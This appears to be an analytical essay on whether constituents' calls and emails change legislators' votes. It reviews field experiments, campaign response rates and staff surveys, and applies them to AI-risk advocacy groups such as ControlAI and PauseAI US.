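Suppose someone is deciding whether to phone their House member about a bill on superintelligence. Bergan (2015) reports a field experiment in which legislators who got at least one constituent's call in favour of a bill were 11 to 12 percent more likely to support it. If we treat that as 12 percentage points and assume that 20 callers contribute equally, each call adds 0.6 of a point. If there is also a one in 10,000 chance that this member's vote decides whether the bill becomes law, then p, the chance that one call changes the outcome, is 0.006 × 0.0001, or six in ten million.

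For B, suppose the law would cut the caller's own chance of dying by one percentage point. American regulators value preventing one death at upwards of $10 million, so B would be about $100,000, and p × B comes to six cents. If the caller's time is worth $20 an hour, D has to make up the rest:

| Action | Time | Cost (C) | D needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a message somebody else drafted | 3 minutes | $1 | 94 cents |
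| Look up the office and write an email | 45 minutes | $15 | $14.94 |
| Travel to a meeting at the district office | 4 hours | $80 | $79.94 |

The inputs are guesses, but changing them would have little effect on the conclusion that D and C determine what people do when p is this small. Persuading a caller that the law is twice as valuable adds six cents to p × B, while cutting a 45-minute email to three minutes saves the writer $14 worth of time. Even if a meeting were a hundred times as persuasive as a call, p × B would be only $6.

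The result is very different if the caller cares about other people. Suppose they value each of the other 340 million or so Americans at a thousandth of what they value themselves. B is then about $34 billion, and p × B is about $20,000. By that calculation, almost everyone who believes the warnings should be phoning Congress all week, but they obviously aren't. Perhaps people value strangers far less than that, but more likely they never do the calculation. The formula is more useful for identifying what a campaign can change than for describing how people decide.

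Critics have mostly objected to D, the satisfaction a person gets from acting. Whenever someone acts, a theorist can assume they got enough satisfaction to explain it, which makes the theory true by definition. *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting* (2006), a short retrospective on the article of the same title, concedes that D raised this question. It adds that the original aim was to show that voters respond to how close an election is. The criticism is much weaker if researchers can change D alone and see whether people behave differently.

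Before a 2006 primary election in Michigan, Alan Gerber, Donald Green and Christopher Larimer sent letters to tens of thousands of households. About 30 percent of people who got no letter voted. A letter that appealed to civic duty raised turnout by about two points. A letter that listed which neighbours had voted in earlier elections, and promised an updated list afterwards, raised it by about eight. The second letter worked because people didn't want their neighbours to know they had stayed at home, not because it made voting easier or the election closer.

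An AI campaign can't copy that letter, because nobody publishes a list of who has written to Congress, and many people would resent such a letter. A local group can do something milder by asking each member at the next meeting whether they made their call.

Telling supporters how many others have already written is riskier. Before a pro-democracy march in Hong Kong in 2016, the economist Davide Cantoni and colleagues told some students how many other students planned to go. Students who learned that turnout would be higher than they had thought became less likely to go, as Olson would have predicted. So a line such as "30,000 people have already contacted their lawmakers" could encourage some readers and give others an excuse not to write.

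### Can't, don't want to, or nobody asked

Verba, Schlozman and Brady, whose survey showed how much more often the rich contact officials, asked why people don't take part. Their answer, according to Wikisum's *Brady, Verba, and Schlozman*, a set of graduate students' notes, is that people can't, don't want to, or weren't asked. Political scientists call this the civic voluntarism model, and Democratic Audit describes it as one of the classic explanations of political activity.

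*Beyond SES* (Brady, Verba and Schlozman, 1995) focuses mainly on the first of those reasons. It identifies time, money and civic skills (the ability to communicate and organise) as the resources people need. People learn these skills partly when young and partly as adults, at work, in organisations and in church. Somebody who writes reports or chairs meetings for a living can email an MP without much thought, but the same email may be a serious obstacle for somebody who has never had to do either, even if they have an evening free.

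Money matters partly because it buys time. Rosenstone and Hansen point out that people can pay someone else to clean the house, cook dinner or look after the children, and that the poor face harder choices about what to give up. The example above valued everyone's hour at $20, which hides this difference. A four-hour trip to a district office is inconvenient for a salaried worker, but someone paid by the hour could lose a shift.

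Campaigns make the imbalance worse by the way they choose whom to ask. According to the Scholars Strategy Network, people who recruit others into politics look for those who are likely to agree and to be effective, for instance by making a large donation or writing a compelling email. The network finds the same tilt towards affluent and educated people in online requests. PauseAI US recruited in much the same way, looking for local leaders who already knew about AI governance. This is a sensible use of an organiser's time, but it means that most people are never asked.

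The best evidence on how much asking matters comes from a Brexit campaign. In July 2019 People's Vote, which campaigned for a second referendum, had a form on its website that looked up a visitor's MP by postcode. *Mobilising support when the stakes are high*, by Turnbull-Dugarte, Townsley and colleagues, reports an experiment with 119,362 of its supporters who had not yet used the form and whose MPs had not backed a second referendum. The campaign emailed a random four fifths of them, asking them to write to their MP, and did not email the rest.

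Within a week, about 3.5 percent of the people who got an email had used the form, against 0.12 percent (29 of nearly 24,000) of those who didn't get one. The second group could have used the same form, which was prominent on the campaign's website. They had also registered with the campaign, and Brexit was in the news every day. An easy tool therefore achieved very little by itself, though the email may have worked partly because it linked to the form, which saved people the trouble of finding it.

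The emails seem to have been in addition to those people would have sent anyway, since traffic on WriteToThem, the best-known British site for contacting MPs, hardly changed that week. They came to nine or ten for each of 346 MPs. The researchers registered their plan beforehand, which is reassuring because one of them worked for People's Vote at the time.

But Brexit was about as prominent as an issue can be, and supporters of a second referendum were on average better educated than their opponents. AI existential risk also attracts educated supporters, but most of them have never seen it dominate the news for three years, as Brexit did. A rate of 3.5 percent is probably close to the most an AI campaign can expect from one email.

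### Taking the costs one at a time

Turnbull-Dugarte and colleagues describe their experiment as the first to test whether people will lobby their legislators when a campaign asks them to. Most experiments on scripts, reminders and pressure have been about voting, so a campaigner has to guess how well the results apply to contacting legislators.

Finding the right office used to take effort, but software has removed nearly all of it. The phone tool in *Grassroots action workshop* rings the supporter, then connects them in turn to the Washington offices of their House member and both senators. The supporter presses the star key to move to the next office, so they don't have to look up and dial three numbers. However, the result from People's Vote suggests that few people will use even the best tool until somebody points them to it.

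Knowing what to say is harder, and most tools deal with it by supplying a draft. The nearest thing to evidence comes from M+R, a consultancy that publishes yearly figures on how nonprofits' emails, texts and adverts perform. Its 2026 report covers 180 nonprofits, mostly American. In it, 2.3 percent of people who received a typical advocacy email clicked on a link, and 1.4 percent completed the action. These are separate medians, so dividing one by the other is rough, but it suggests that about six in ten of those who click finish. Even if a better draft persuaded everyone who clicked to finish, the response would rise only to 2.3 percent, because almost none of the other recipients saw the form.

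Drafts probably matter more to people who want to write something of their own. A chatbot can now turn a few minutes of spoken thoughts into ten short emails on different aspects of the subject, one to send every other week. Preparing all ten might take half an hour. It's unclear whether a legislator's office learns anything from emails that are so easy to produce.

For small actions, lack of time may be the least important obstacle, though it's the one campaigners talk about most. Of the People's Vote supporters who wrote within a week, 94 percent did so within three days. If the main obstacle had been finding three minutes, more people would probably have written later in the week. By then, the email was presumably buried in their inboxes. A reminder on the fourth day might have brought in more people, but the campaign didn't test one.

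Asking people when they will act can also help. In 2008 David Nickerson and Todd Rogers had callers ask Pennsylvania voters what time they would go to the polls, where they would be coming from and what they would be doing beforehand. These questions raised turnout by about four percentage points, while an ordinary call encouraging people to vote had no clear effect. The questions worked mainly in households with one eligible voter, perhaps because couples had already made a plan together. An AI campaign could similarly ask supporters which lunch break they will use to call their senator.

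Larger actions really do take time, and a campaign can't do much about it except bring the meeting closer or hold it by video.

Fear of looking ignorant puts off people who have the time. A three-minute task can take them much longer, as it did for the Australian volunteer who spent six hours on a first email. The Arizona group addressed this by having people call in the evening, Eastern Time, so that they always reached voicemail and could re-record the message if they stumbled. On its page, the group tells supporters that the number of calls matters more than exactly what they say, which is encouraging for nervous callers. Nobody seems to have measured whether people who start with voicemail later talk to staff.

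Some people also dislike contacting a politician who disagrees with them. David Broockman and Timothy Ryan found that Americans are more likely to write to legislators from their own party. The People's Vote experiment tested this by telling half of the people it emailed that their MP had not supported a second referendum. This made no difference on average, but it made past donors to the campaign more likely to write and everyone else, if anything, slightly less likely. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. If it holds, a campaign should mention an opponent's record to its keenest supporters but not to newcomers. This would be a problem for AI campaigns, which need newcomers in Republican seats.

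People also have to choose among causes. Someone who worries about AI may also worry about climate change and abortion, and gets emails from groups working on each. A typical nonprofit in M+R's report sent each subscriber 50 emails in 2025, of which 31 asked for money and only two asked for political action. ControlAI's MicroCommit picks one small task a week, so people have less to choose, but they still have to decide that AI deserves the five minutes.

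Half of the People's Vote emails tried to add urgency by warning that Parliament would soon close for the summer and that only 59 days would remain after it returned. These emails did no better than the others, among donors or anyone else, perhaps because the supporters already knew. In 2021, Australian voters were invited to a telephone town hall with their MP. A plain invitation generally did as well as or better than one that gave a reason to join, though people who had been given a reason stayed on the line longer. On this evidence, a campaign gains more by asking people at all than by improving the arguments in the request.

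### Whether a small act leads to a larger one

Campaigners who start by asking people to send an email usually hope that it will lead to a phone call, and then to a meeting. Sceptics fear that people who send the email will feel they have done enough. The best-known research on the question is a set of experiments that Kirk Kristofferson, Katherine White and John Peloza published in 2014 on "token support", their term for small gestures for a cause that take little effort.

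In one study, researchers approached people on a Canadian campus in the days before Remembrance Day. They gave some a free poppy to wear openly, gave others one in an envelope, and gave the rest none. A little further on, another researcher asked them all to donate to veterans. Those with a poppy in an envelope gave more than those wearing one. The proposed explanation is that a public gesture satisfies the wish to look good, while a private one reminds people of what they value.

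People wearing the poppy didn't give less than people who had no poppy, so this result doesn't show that small acts replace larger ones, though critics of online activism often cite it as proof. The public gesture just didn't lead people to give more. An email to a legislator is private, so on this evidence it is a better first step than a badge or a social media post. A campaign that urges people to post about the email they sent might undo some of the benefit.

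Other experiments have had mixed results. In one, people who signed an online petition were more likely to give to a related charity afterwards. In others, people who had done something easy online became less willing to attend events in person, apparently because they thought they had already made a real contribution. Four more recent experiments, with about 1,200 people in total, looked at symbolic gestures of support for a disadvantaged group. People who chose to make the gesture came to see themselves as part of the cause, and those who saw themselves this way were more likely to donate. The gesture did not have this effect when the researchers told people to make it.

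Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour and offered the second action immediately, whereas real campaigns have to hold people's interest for months. Science News' *Online causes may attract more clicks than commitments* describes the first long-term study of donations in a very large online movement, the Save Darfur cause on Facebook, which attracted over a million members. Well under 1 percent of them ever gave money through it, and most never recruited anyone. But joining took one click, and many members would never have given money anyway, so the figures don't show that joining discouraged anyone from doing more.

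Many nonprofits send people who have just completed an advocacy form to a donation page, and M+R reports that 0.34 percent of them give. That is nearly seven times the 0.05 percent response rate for an ordinary fundraising email. People who fill in forms are already keener than the rest of the mailing list, which must explain some of the gap. Still, the gap is hard to reconcile with the idea that people who have just acted feel they have done enough. ControlAI or PauseAI US could easily replace the donation request with an invitation to a local meeting and count how many people accept.

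### What happens on a mailing list

ControlAI's response rate of around 2 percent is above M+R's median of 1.4 percent for nonprofits' advocacy emails. That median covers only simple actions, such as signing a petition or emailing a decision-maker, and excludes phone calls and events. An earlier edition, *Benchmark Yourself* (2025), gave 1.8 percent. The difference doesn't show a decline, because different nonprofits take part each year and M+R warns against comparing editions.

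VoterVoice reports a much higher rate of 6.9 percent, but it sells software for contacting officials and has an interest in a high number. Some of its clients may also have members whose jobs depend on the law in question, and Olson would have expected those people to respond more.

A typical advocacy text got a 2.6 percent response rate, nearly twice that of email, though down from the previous year. The main drawback of texting is that nonprofits have only 176 numbers to text for every 1,000 email addresses.

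In 2025, a typical nonprofit's emails prompted 0.14 actions per subscriber, or about one action every seven years. If each took three minutes, the average subscriber gave 25 seconds a year. A list of 100,000 people would provide about 700 hours a year, which is less than two PauseAI US group leaders would give at the top of the range expected of them. Most subscribers give nothing and a few give a great deal, but the average suggests that a campaign shouldn't plan on getting even five minutes a week from most of the people on its list.

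In a typical year, 12 percent of a list's subscribers also unsubscribe, and another 4 percent are lost because their addresses stop working. M+R's nonprofits still grew their lists by 5 percent, but new subscribers don't replace experienced volunteers.

M+R doesn't report how many people who take one political action take another, which is the number campaigners most need, but it does report how many donors give again. Of people who first gave online in 2024, 24 percent gave again in 2025. Among 2024 donors who had also given in an earlier year, 66 percent did. If activists resemble donors, it is hard to get people to act a second time, but those who have acted in two different years are fairly likely to continue.

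Monthly donors stay much longer, with 71 percent still giving after a year. Their donations continue automatically unless they cancel. A campaign can't make constituents' calls to Congress automatic. The closest substitute is probably a fixed time each month when a local group calls together, since members who miss it have to explain themselves to the others.

### From 100,000 people to a few dozen

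The table uses these rates to estimate what a campaign gets from 100,000 people who see its videos or adverts. "Still acting" means contacting a legislator again at least six months after the first time.

| Stage | Share who continue | People left | Where the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| See the campaign | – | 100,000 | Starting point |
| Join the mailing list | 1% | 1,000 | Assumed |
| Contact a legislator once | 17% | 170 | Sourced: ControlAI, April 2026 |
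| Still acting after six months | 24% | about 40 | Assumed: M+R's rate for new donors |

The 1 percent sign-up rate is an assumption, because ControlAI counts views, not people. It had one subscriber for every 1,100 views, so the rate would be 1 percent only if each person saw about 11 pieces of its content. If each person saw only one, fewer than 100 of them would join, and three or four would still be acting after six months. The 17 percent figure also comes from a list built up over more than a year, and is right only if everyone who wrote was on it.

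The last rate is the least reliable, because it measures donors giving money again rather than people writing to a legislator again, and the donors had until the end of the next calendar year to do it. As a rough check, about 1 percent of ControlAI's list said they would give five minutes a week. That would be 11 of these 1,000 subscribers, and some of them wouldn't follow through. Writing once every few months is much easier, so the number who would keep writing could well be higher than 11, but 40 is probably optimistic.

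Even 40 people spread across the United States would average about one for every 11 House districts, too few for any office to notice. If all 100,000 people the campaign reached lived in one district, they would be about one in eight of its residents, and the member would keep hearing from the same 40 people. Few campaigns could reach that much of a district, but the comparison shows why ControlAI prefers to concentrate on selected states.

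A campaign can double the 40 people still acting by finding another 1,000 subscribers or by keeping twice as many of the people who write. The subscribers would cost about $9,000 at the price ControlAI expects to pay, or $2,810 at M+R's median of $2.81 for each new contact from advertising. That is about $220 or $70 for each additional person still acting. To keep more of the people who write, an organiser could spend 15 minutes on the phone with each of the 170 who wrote once, asking what reply they got and when they will write again. This would take 43 hours, or about $1,300 at $30 an hour. The calls would be better value than advertising at ControlAI's price if they kept six more people active, or at M+R's price if they kept 19. Nobody has published a trial of such calls, but a campaign with a few thousand recent senders could run one in six months.

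## Whether messages from constituents move legislators

Keeping a few dozen people writing is worth the effort only if legislators take notice. It is hard to tell whether they do, because supporters tend to write to legislators who already agree with them, and a popular bill attracts both letters and votes. A correlation between letters and votes therefore doesn't show that the letters changed anything. The Monkey Cage's *Does Constituent Contact Matter?* (2013) reports that two political scientists discussed whether contacting a senator makes a difference, after a reader asked. Neither could recall a study of that narrow question, which they blamed on a lack of data.

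One such study had in fact come out four years earlier. In it, Daniel Bergan, now at Michigan State University, avoided the problem by randomly choosing which legislators would hear from constituents. He and Richard Cole later used the same method in Michigan, and these two field experiments are still the main evidence that contact changes votes.

### Emails in New Hampshire, calls in Michigan

The first experiment, published in 2009, tested emails from supporters of Clean Air Works for New Hampshire, a coalition that wanted the state to make workplaces smoke-free. Bergan randomly divided 120 of New Hampshire's 424 state legislators into two groups, and the coalition's software sent the emails to only one group, according to Magee's *Experiments in Advocacy* (2020). The emails raised support on critical votes by an estimated 20 percentage points, according to MSUToday's *Ask the expert*.

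Each legislator in the email group got only about three emails, according to *Writing Your Representatives*, an Effective Altruism Forum review of this research. But a member of the New Hampshire House represents only about 3,000 people, so that is about one email for every 1,000 residents. The same rate would mean about 760 emails to a member of the US House. The estimate is also rough. If each group had 60 legislators and about half of them supported the bill, a simple comparison would be uncertain by around 18 percentage points in either direction, though adjusting for legislators' earlier votes would narrow that.

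In the second experiment, Bergan and Cole (*Call Your Legislator*, 2015) worked with a health charity that wanted every Michigan school district to have a policy against bullying. They included all 148 members of the state legislature. To make the groups alike, they first sorted the legislators by chamber, party, committee, past votes on bullying and the partisan lean of the district. One group was to get no calls, and the others 22, 33 or 65 calls each, spread evenly over two weeks.

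A consulting firm recruited the callers by phoning registered voters. It told them about Matt Epling, a Michigan teenager who had died by suicide after older students assaulted him, and asked whether they would speak to their legislator. The firm immediately connected anyone who agreed, at no charge, and told them to give their name and urge support for the bill. These callers weren't activists, and many had probably never thought about the bill before the firm phoned them.

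Legislators assigned to receive calls were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. Bergan found no detectable difference in the effect between the parties or between safe and competitive districts. He and Cole checked ten characteristics, and only being a Republican seemed to change the effect, but that result disappeared once they corrected for running ten tests. With only 148 legislators, they could have missed quite a large difference.

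More calls didn't produce more support. The legislators with a target of 65 calls responded slightly less than the others, though the gap could easily be due to chance. The earlier estimate that each call adds 0.6 of a percentage point is therefore only an average, and the first few calls may produce most of the effect. Nobody knows how few would be enough, because the lowest target was 22 calls.

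If this held in Congress, a campaign would do better to reach a modest number of people in every district than a large number in a few. ControlAI's plan to concentrate its supporters in swing states could give it around 500 callers or writers per district, when a few dozen might be enough. But a U.S. House member represents about eight times as many people as a member of the Michigan House, so 22 calls in Michigan might be equivalent to about 190 in Congress. A single email to ControlAI's list in spring 2026 would have produced about six messages per U.S. House district.

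### What the experiments can't settle

Bergan expects constituents to have less influence on issues that get more publicity and divide the parties. He describes the bullying bill as fairly low-profile, with no settled party positions. The state senate had passed a version earlier that year that critics attacked for exempting some bullying, and the press covered the dispute, but most legislators still had little reason to fear voting for the bill. A ban on superintelligence would be a far harder vote, because it could cost companies billions of dollars and the president opposes restrictions.

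Both experiments also took place just before a vote, so legislators had to take a side anyway. Most of ControlAI's messages have gone to legislators who had no bill on extinction risk to vote on, so they could agree with the message and do nothing.

Messages that move some votes may still not change the law. New Hampshire's senate rejected a smoke-free bill by 12 votes to 11 and passed one by 17 to 7 the next year. In between, voters replaced three senators who opposed the first bill with three who supported it, according to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *New Hampshire’s Smoke-Free Law is…*. The election may have done more than the emails to pass the law, although the bill Bergan studied may not be the one that became law.

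*Writing Your Representatives* uses the two experiments to estimate how many messages it takes to change the result of a vote. It scales down the measured effects to be cautious, considers how often a small shift would have reversed a past vote, and adjusts the Congress estimate for the larger population it represents and the heavier mail it receives. The median estimate is 17,000 messages for the Michigan legislature and 2.2 million for Congress (range 810,000 to 17 million). If volunteers' time is priced at a rate that suits the forum's well-paid readers, changing one result in Congress would cost about $58 million.

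This is the most careful estimate available, but it treats every message as equally useful, and the Michigan results suggest that some are more useful than others. The author says the model works only for campaigns of normal size, and that nobody could force a result by sending millions of messages. The model also covers only bills that reach a vote, and party leaders decide whether most bills get that far.

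### Experiments and records that found less

Few people have tried to repeat Bergan's work. An experiment by Yan (2020) found that a phone call from an interest group's staff did not make state legislators more likely to support the group's bill. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) found some evidence that calls from constituents did persuade them.

Camp and colleagues ran four experiments with people who lobbied state legislatures, and found no effect in any of them. The most relevant took place in a Southern state in 2016. A disabled veteran who had once interned in the legislature briefed members face to face about bills to help veterans. He met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him, and they became no more likely to cosponsor the bills. A member of the legislature's staff gave the same information to other legislators, and their support rose by about four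 percentage points.

Like volunteers at a PauseAI meeting, the veteran was well informed and cared a lot about the bills. But he went to legislators from all over the state, so he wasn't a constituent of most of them. Together with Yan's result, this suggests that where a visitor votes matters more than how well they argue. The staff member's success shows that information can also persuade, if it comes from someone who isn't trying to win. However, *Writing Your Representatives* points out that the lobbyists in these experiments contacted each legislator only once or twice, while lobbying usually depends on longer relationships.

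Other evidence comes from records of real contact. *Constituent pressure may be more effective than lobbying* (Smith 2015), by a former Missouri state senator, found that campaign contributions had no statistically significant effect on policy outcomes, while contact from constituents seemed to have a substantial one. But constituents may write more about bills that are already likely to pass, a problem with such records that Bergan designed his experiments to avoid.

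The New Hampshire House now gives people a much easier way to express an opinion, by letting them register for or against a bill online before a hearing. They did so over 170,000 times in 2025. Citizens Count's *Want to influence votes in the NH House?* compared these sign-ins with the committees' recommendations. Committees agreed with the majority of sign-ins after 49 percent of hearings, which looks no better than chance. They agreed 64 percent of the time when fewer than ten people had signed in, but only about a third of the time when 100 or more had.

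That doesn't mean the sign-ins were useless or harmful. Republicans controlled the committees, while people who signed in mostly favoured Democrats' bills. If committees had gone only by the sponsor's party, they would have agreed with the majority of sign-ins about 434 times out of 963. They agreed 471 times, slightly more than party alone would predict, though committees and the public may simply have liked the same bills. The bills with over 1,000 sign-ins were nearly all about subjects such as abortion, vaccines and schools, on which legislators had probably made up their minds.

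Signing in online is less personal than calling or emailing, so this is a poor test of the tools that AI campaigns use. It is still a reasonable warning about what could happen to those tools if AI becomes as partisan as abortion.

### What congressional staff say about their mail

No experiment has shown constituents' messages changing votes in Congress, so campaigners often rely on surveys of staff. The best known, published in 2011, is from the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that advises congressional offices. The foundation asked staff how much each kind of contact would influence an undecided member. Nearly all said a visit from a constituent would have at least some influence, and almost half said it would have a lot. According to Public Citizen's *Personalized emails are key to boosting grassroots influence*, 88 percent said personalised emails influence their member,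 and about a fifth of those said they do so a lot. Slightly over half thought form messages had some influence, but almost nobody thought they had a lot. A survey the foundation published in 2017 ranked the kinds of contact in much the same order.

Staff rated personal calls, letters and emails similarly, with calls slightly lower, so people who hate phoning may lose little by writing instead. They rated lobbyists below all of these but above form messages. The low rating for lobbyists is hard to take at face value, because staff know they ought to care more about constituents. *Writing Your Representatives* reports that lobbyists said the opposite, though lobbyists have their own reasons to say so.

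Staff also know less about their constituents than they think. In 2016 the political scientists Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes asked about 100 senior congressional staff to guess how many people in their district or state supported each of five policies. The guesses, published in 2019, were often far from what polling suggested. More than nine in ten staff underestimated support for background checks on gun buyers. Staff who relied more on business and conservative groups for information had more distorted views of what their constituents wanted.

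The same researchers gave the staff descriptions of imaginary batches of letters, varying who had sent them. Staff thought letters from a large company's employees were more representative of the constituency than letters from ordinary constituents. An office that doesn't know what voters think about AI can learn from their messages, but it may treat those messages as coming from a few enthusiasts while it listens to an AI company that employs people nearby.

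Legislators also discount people who disagree with them. When Daniel Butler and Adam Dynes showed state and local politicians a made-up letter on a controversial policy, those who disagreed with it rated the writer as less knowledgeable. Bergan, Hillary Shulman and Dustin Carnahan found the same with local politicians and an email about the minimum wage. The politicians who disagreed also thought the writer less sincere and less representative of the community, and were more likely to think the email was a form letter. When the email cited a study, politicians were more willing to believe that the writer understood the issue, and the citation did not lower the other ratings. It helped less when the writer only claimed to have read a lot about the issue. Neither study measured votes, but citing a study is easy to do in an email to a sceptical Republican.

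Getting a meeting is a separate problem. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* describes an experiment in which Kalla and Broockman worked with a grassroots group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. Some requests described the attendees as local constituents and others as local campaign donors. Magee reports that senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often for the donors. If PauseAI US volunteers get a meeting with only a junior aide, it's not necessarily because they wrote a bad email. The sender's apparent race also affects whether legislators reply. In an earlier experiment by Butler and Broockman, state legislators answered 60.5 percent of emails from a sender with a typically white name and 55.3 percent of identical emails from one with a typically Black name.

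### Why an easier message counts for less

Legislative staff rank visits above personal letters, and personal letters above form messages, which roughly matches how much effort each takes. This fits the argument that effort shows commitment, although committed people also send form messages.

Suppose that 1,000 voters in a district care enough about AI to change their vote over it, while another 20,000 agree with them but rarely think about it. A campaign offers both groups a form message that takes three minutes. A fifth of the first group sends it, and so do 2 percent of the second. Writing a letter from scratch takes 45 minutes, so only 5 percent of the first group and one in 2,000 of the second do it. The office would get:

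| Sender | Form messages | Personal letters |
|---|---|---|
| Would change their vote over AI | 200 | 50 |
| Agree but rarely think about it | 400 | 10 |
| Share from people who would change their vote | 33% | 83% |

The numbers are invented, but they show what a campaign gives up by making a message easier to send. The form message brings in four times as many of the voters a politician most needs to worry about, but an aide can't tell which senders they are. A letter is far better evidence about the person who wrote it. An office that knew the proportions would still learn more from 600 form messages than from 60 letters, since the form messages imply 200 such voters and the letters imply 50. But a busy office is more likely to divide the total by some rule of thumb or ignore the whole batch.

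In *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* (2017), the political scientist John Cluverius argues that 10,000 emails now cost a campaign about the same as 100, so a large number no longer shows a legislator's office that people care about the issue. He found that a higher volume of messages made no difference to legislators' responsiveness on prominent issues and reduced it on less prominent ones. The Public Affairs Council's *High-Volume Messaging 'No Longer Works'* repeats the finding as a warning to organisers.

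The two findings may be compatible, although they seem to conflict because Bergan and Cole's calls worked on a bill that was not prominent. Bergan and Cole found a difference between some calls and none, while Cluverius was concerned with the difference between many messages and a few. A legislator can learn from a few messages that somebody in the district cares, whereas a few thousand identical ones mainly show that an organisation can get many people to write.

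The Michigan calls still fit poorly with the idea that a message's influence depends on the effort behind it. Each caller only had to stay on the line and say a sentence or two, and the firm did everything else. The legislators' offices may not have known this and may have taken a live voice as proof of effort. Firms also sell this service to campaigns in Washington, and Washington Examiner's *Off the Hook* explains that calls can influence legislators more than messages sent by newer technology because offices find it harder to judge whether those messages are authentic. If so, a call that software dials for a supporter might keep much of its influence as long as offices hear a real person with a local address.

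### Messages that a chatbot writes

In 2020 Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether legislators could tell when software had written an email. They sent more than 7,000 state legislators about 32,000 emails on subjects such as guns, health and schools, some written by students and the rest by GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. Legislators replied to 17.3 percent of the students' emails and 15.4 percent of GPT-3's, according to Kreps and Kriner's 2023 paper.

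A reply doesn't show how a legislator will vote, and offices send many replies without much thought. But reply rates for human-written and machine-written messages differed by less than two percentage points, even with a model that now looks primitive, so legislators today are unlikely to recognize machine-written messages from the writing alone. The experiment used no real constituents, and an opponent of AI regulation could deliberately send fake constituent messages in the same way. Something similar happened before chatbots, when the Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on its net neutrality rules in 2017. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake.

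The Labour MP's caseworker found AI-written email harder to deal with, but AI also helps people who have trouble writing put a case to their MP much more clearly. The personal letter in the table now takes almost as little effort to produce as the form message. Citing a study to show that you know the subject probably works less well too, since a chatbot can find one in seconds.

Constituents can still include details a chatbot wouldn't know, such as what the member said at a town hall last month or how their employers use AI. They can also follow up by phone.

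### The calls from TikTok users

The strongest warning against mass calls is TikTok's campaign of March 2024. On 7 March the app showed American users a notice urging them to call Congress about a bill that would ban it in the United States unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. Users entered a zip code and the app gave them a number to call. Phones rang all day in congressional offices, and some offices switched theirs off. Staff said many callers were teenagers and some didn't know what the bill was.

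A House committee approved the bill that afternoon, 50 to 0, and the full House passed it six days later, 352 to 65. Some members said the calls had strengthened their support by showing that a company under Chinese influence could get millions of Americans to lobby Congress overnight.

The calls probably didn't cause the result. The bill already had sponsors from both parties and support from the White House, and committee members had a classified briefing before they voted. Members who already planned to vote yes also had good reason to say that the calls had backfired. But an enormous number of calls did fail to stop the bill, even though the callers cared about the app and had an unusually easy way to act.

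The calls from TikTok's users seemed to prove its opponents' case. AI campaigns don't have that problem, but ControlAI is British, so an American opponent could complain about foreign influence on Congress. An AI company would have much more to lose from copying TikTok, because asking its chatbot's users to call Congress against a safety bill would alarm legislators for the same reason. Campaigners can avoid more ordinary mistakes by making sure that callers are old enough to vote, give an address in the district, and can say in a sentence what the bill would do.

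### What 10,000 British emails achieved

The forum evaluation of ControlAI includes the only published estimate of what constituents' emails about extinction risk have achieved. lgonza and a co-author estimate that over 10,000 emails from British subscribers directly led roughly five to ten parliamentarians to sign ControlAI's statement, or about one signature for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails.

They don't explain how they reached this estimate, and it would be hard to get right. Some politicians signed by email or before a briefing started, so a constituent may have prompted them. But ControlAI's staff were also writing to parliamentarians cold, and by the second half of 2025, when most of the constituents' emails went out, signatories were already recommending the campaign to their colleagues. An MP who heard from a constituent, a ControlAI adviser and a friend in the same month might not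 know which of them had been persuasive. The estimate could also be too low, because it leaves out MPs who agreed to a briefing after a constituent wrote and then signed at the briefing.

At face value, the figure is disappointing next to the American experiments. Ten thousand emails would be about 15 for each of the 650 MPs. If all the new supporters were MPs, since peers have no constituents, the emails won over 0.8 to 1.5 percent of the Commons. Legislators shifted by 20 percentage points in New Hampshire and 12 in Michigan. However, they only had to vote for a fairly popular bill, while an MP who signs ControlAI's statement volunteers to put their name to a text that mentions extinction.

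The emails look better when judged by the time they took. At three minutes each, 10,000 emails took 500 hours, or 50 to 100 hours per supporter. ControlAI's three or so parliamentary staff worked perhaps 7,000 hours over 16 months, and if their briefings account for about 80 signatures, each signature took around 90 hours. So untrained volunteers may have won about as much support per hour as the professionals. But most of the cost of the emails was in finding people to send them. At the $9 per subscriber in ControlAI's plans, a British list of 50,000 would cost $450,000, or $45,000 to $90,000 per supporter, although ControlAI can reuse the list for a vote on Sobel's bill.

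ControlAI could find out more by copying Bergan's experiment. It could randomly pick half of the MPs who haven't signed, ask subscribers in their constituencies to write this month, and ask subscribers in the other constituencies to wait until next month. With about 600 MPs, it could detect a rise of five percentage points in the share who sign, but probably not a rise of one. Counting how many MPs agree to a briefing would be more informative, because more of them are likely to agree to that than to sign.

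### The Senate's 99 to 1 vote on state AI laws

American campaigners more often point to the Senate vote of 1 July 2025. That spring, House Republicans had added a clause to Trump's budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate's version tied the freeze to federal money for broadband. Senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze. Common Cause, an American group that campaigns on elections and government ethics, has credited the result to 74,000 calls and letters from its supporters. PauseAI US also asked its newsletter's readers to contact Congress about the freeze.

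If all 74,000 messages went to the Senate and were spread evenly, each senator would have received 740 in the six weeks or so after the House passed the bill, or about 125 a week. *Writing Your Representatives* says members of Congress may now get around 3,000 messages a week, but it found no primary source for the figure. On those numbers, Common Cause's supporters sent only about 4 percent of the mail, though an office would probably have noticed their messages, especially in the last week.

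The margin makes the calls look more powerful than they were. All 47 senators in the Democratic group opposed the freeze, so four Republicans were enough to remove it. The most important was Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, because the freeze threatened her state's recent law to stop AI from imitating musicians' voices. On 29 June she agreed with Ted Cruz, who was leading the effort to keep the freeze, on a weaker five-year version with exceptions for child safety and for artists. She backed out the next day, saying that the new wording still didn't protect them. After that the freeze was bound to lose, and most Republicans had nothing to gain by voting to keep it. Even Cruz voted to remove it. Most of the 99 votes are therefore not evidence either way about whether constituents persuaded senators.

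Other opponents of the freeze had more influence over Republicans than Common Cause did. A Republican senator can ignore a letter from a liberal campaign group much more easily than one from their own governor, and 17 Republican governors had asked Congress to drop the freeze. So had 40 state attorneys general from both parties. Child-safety groups, the music industry and Steve Bannon also opposed it.

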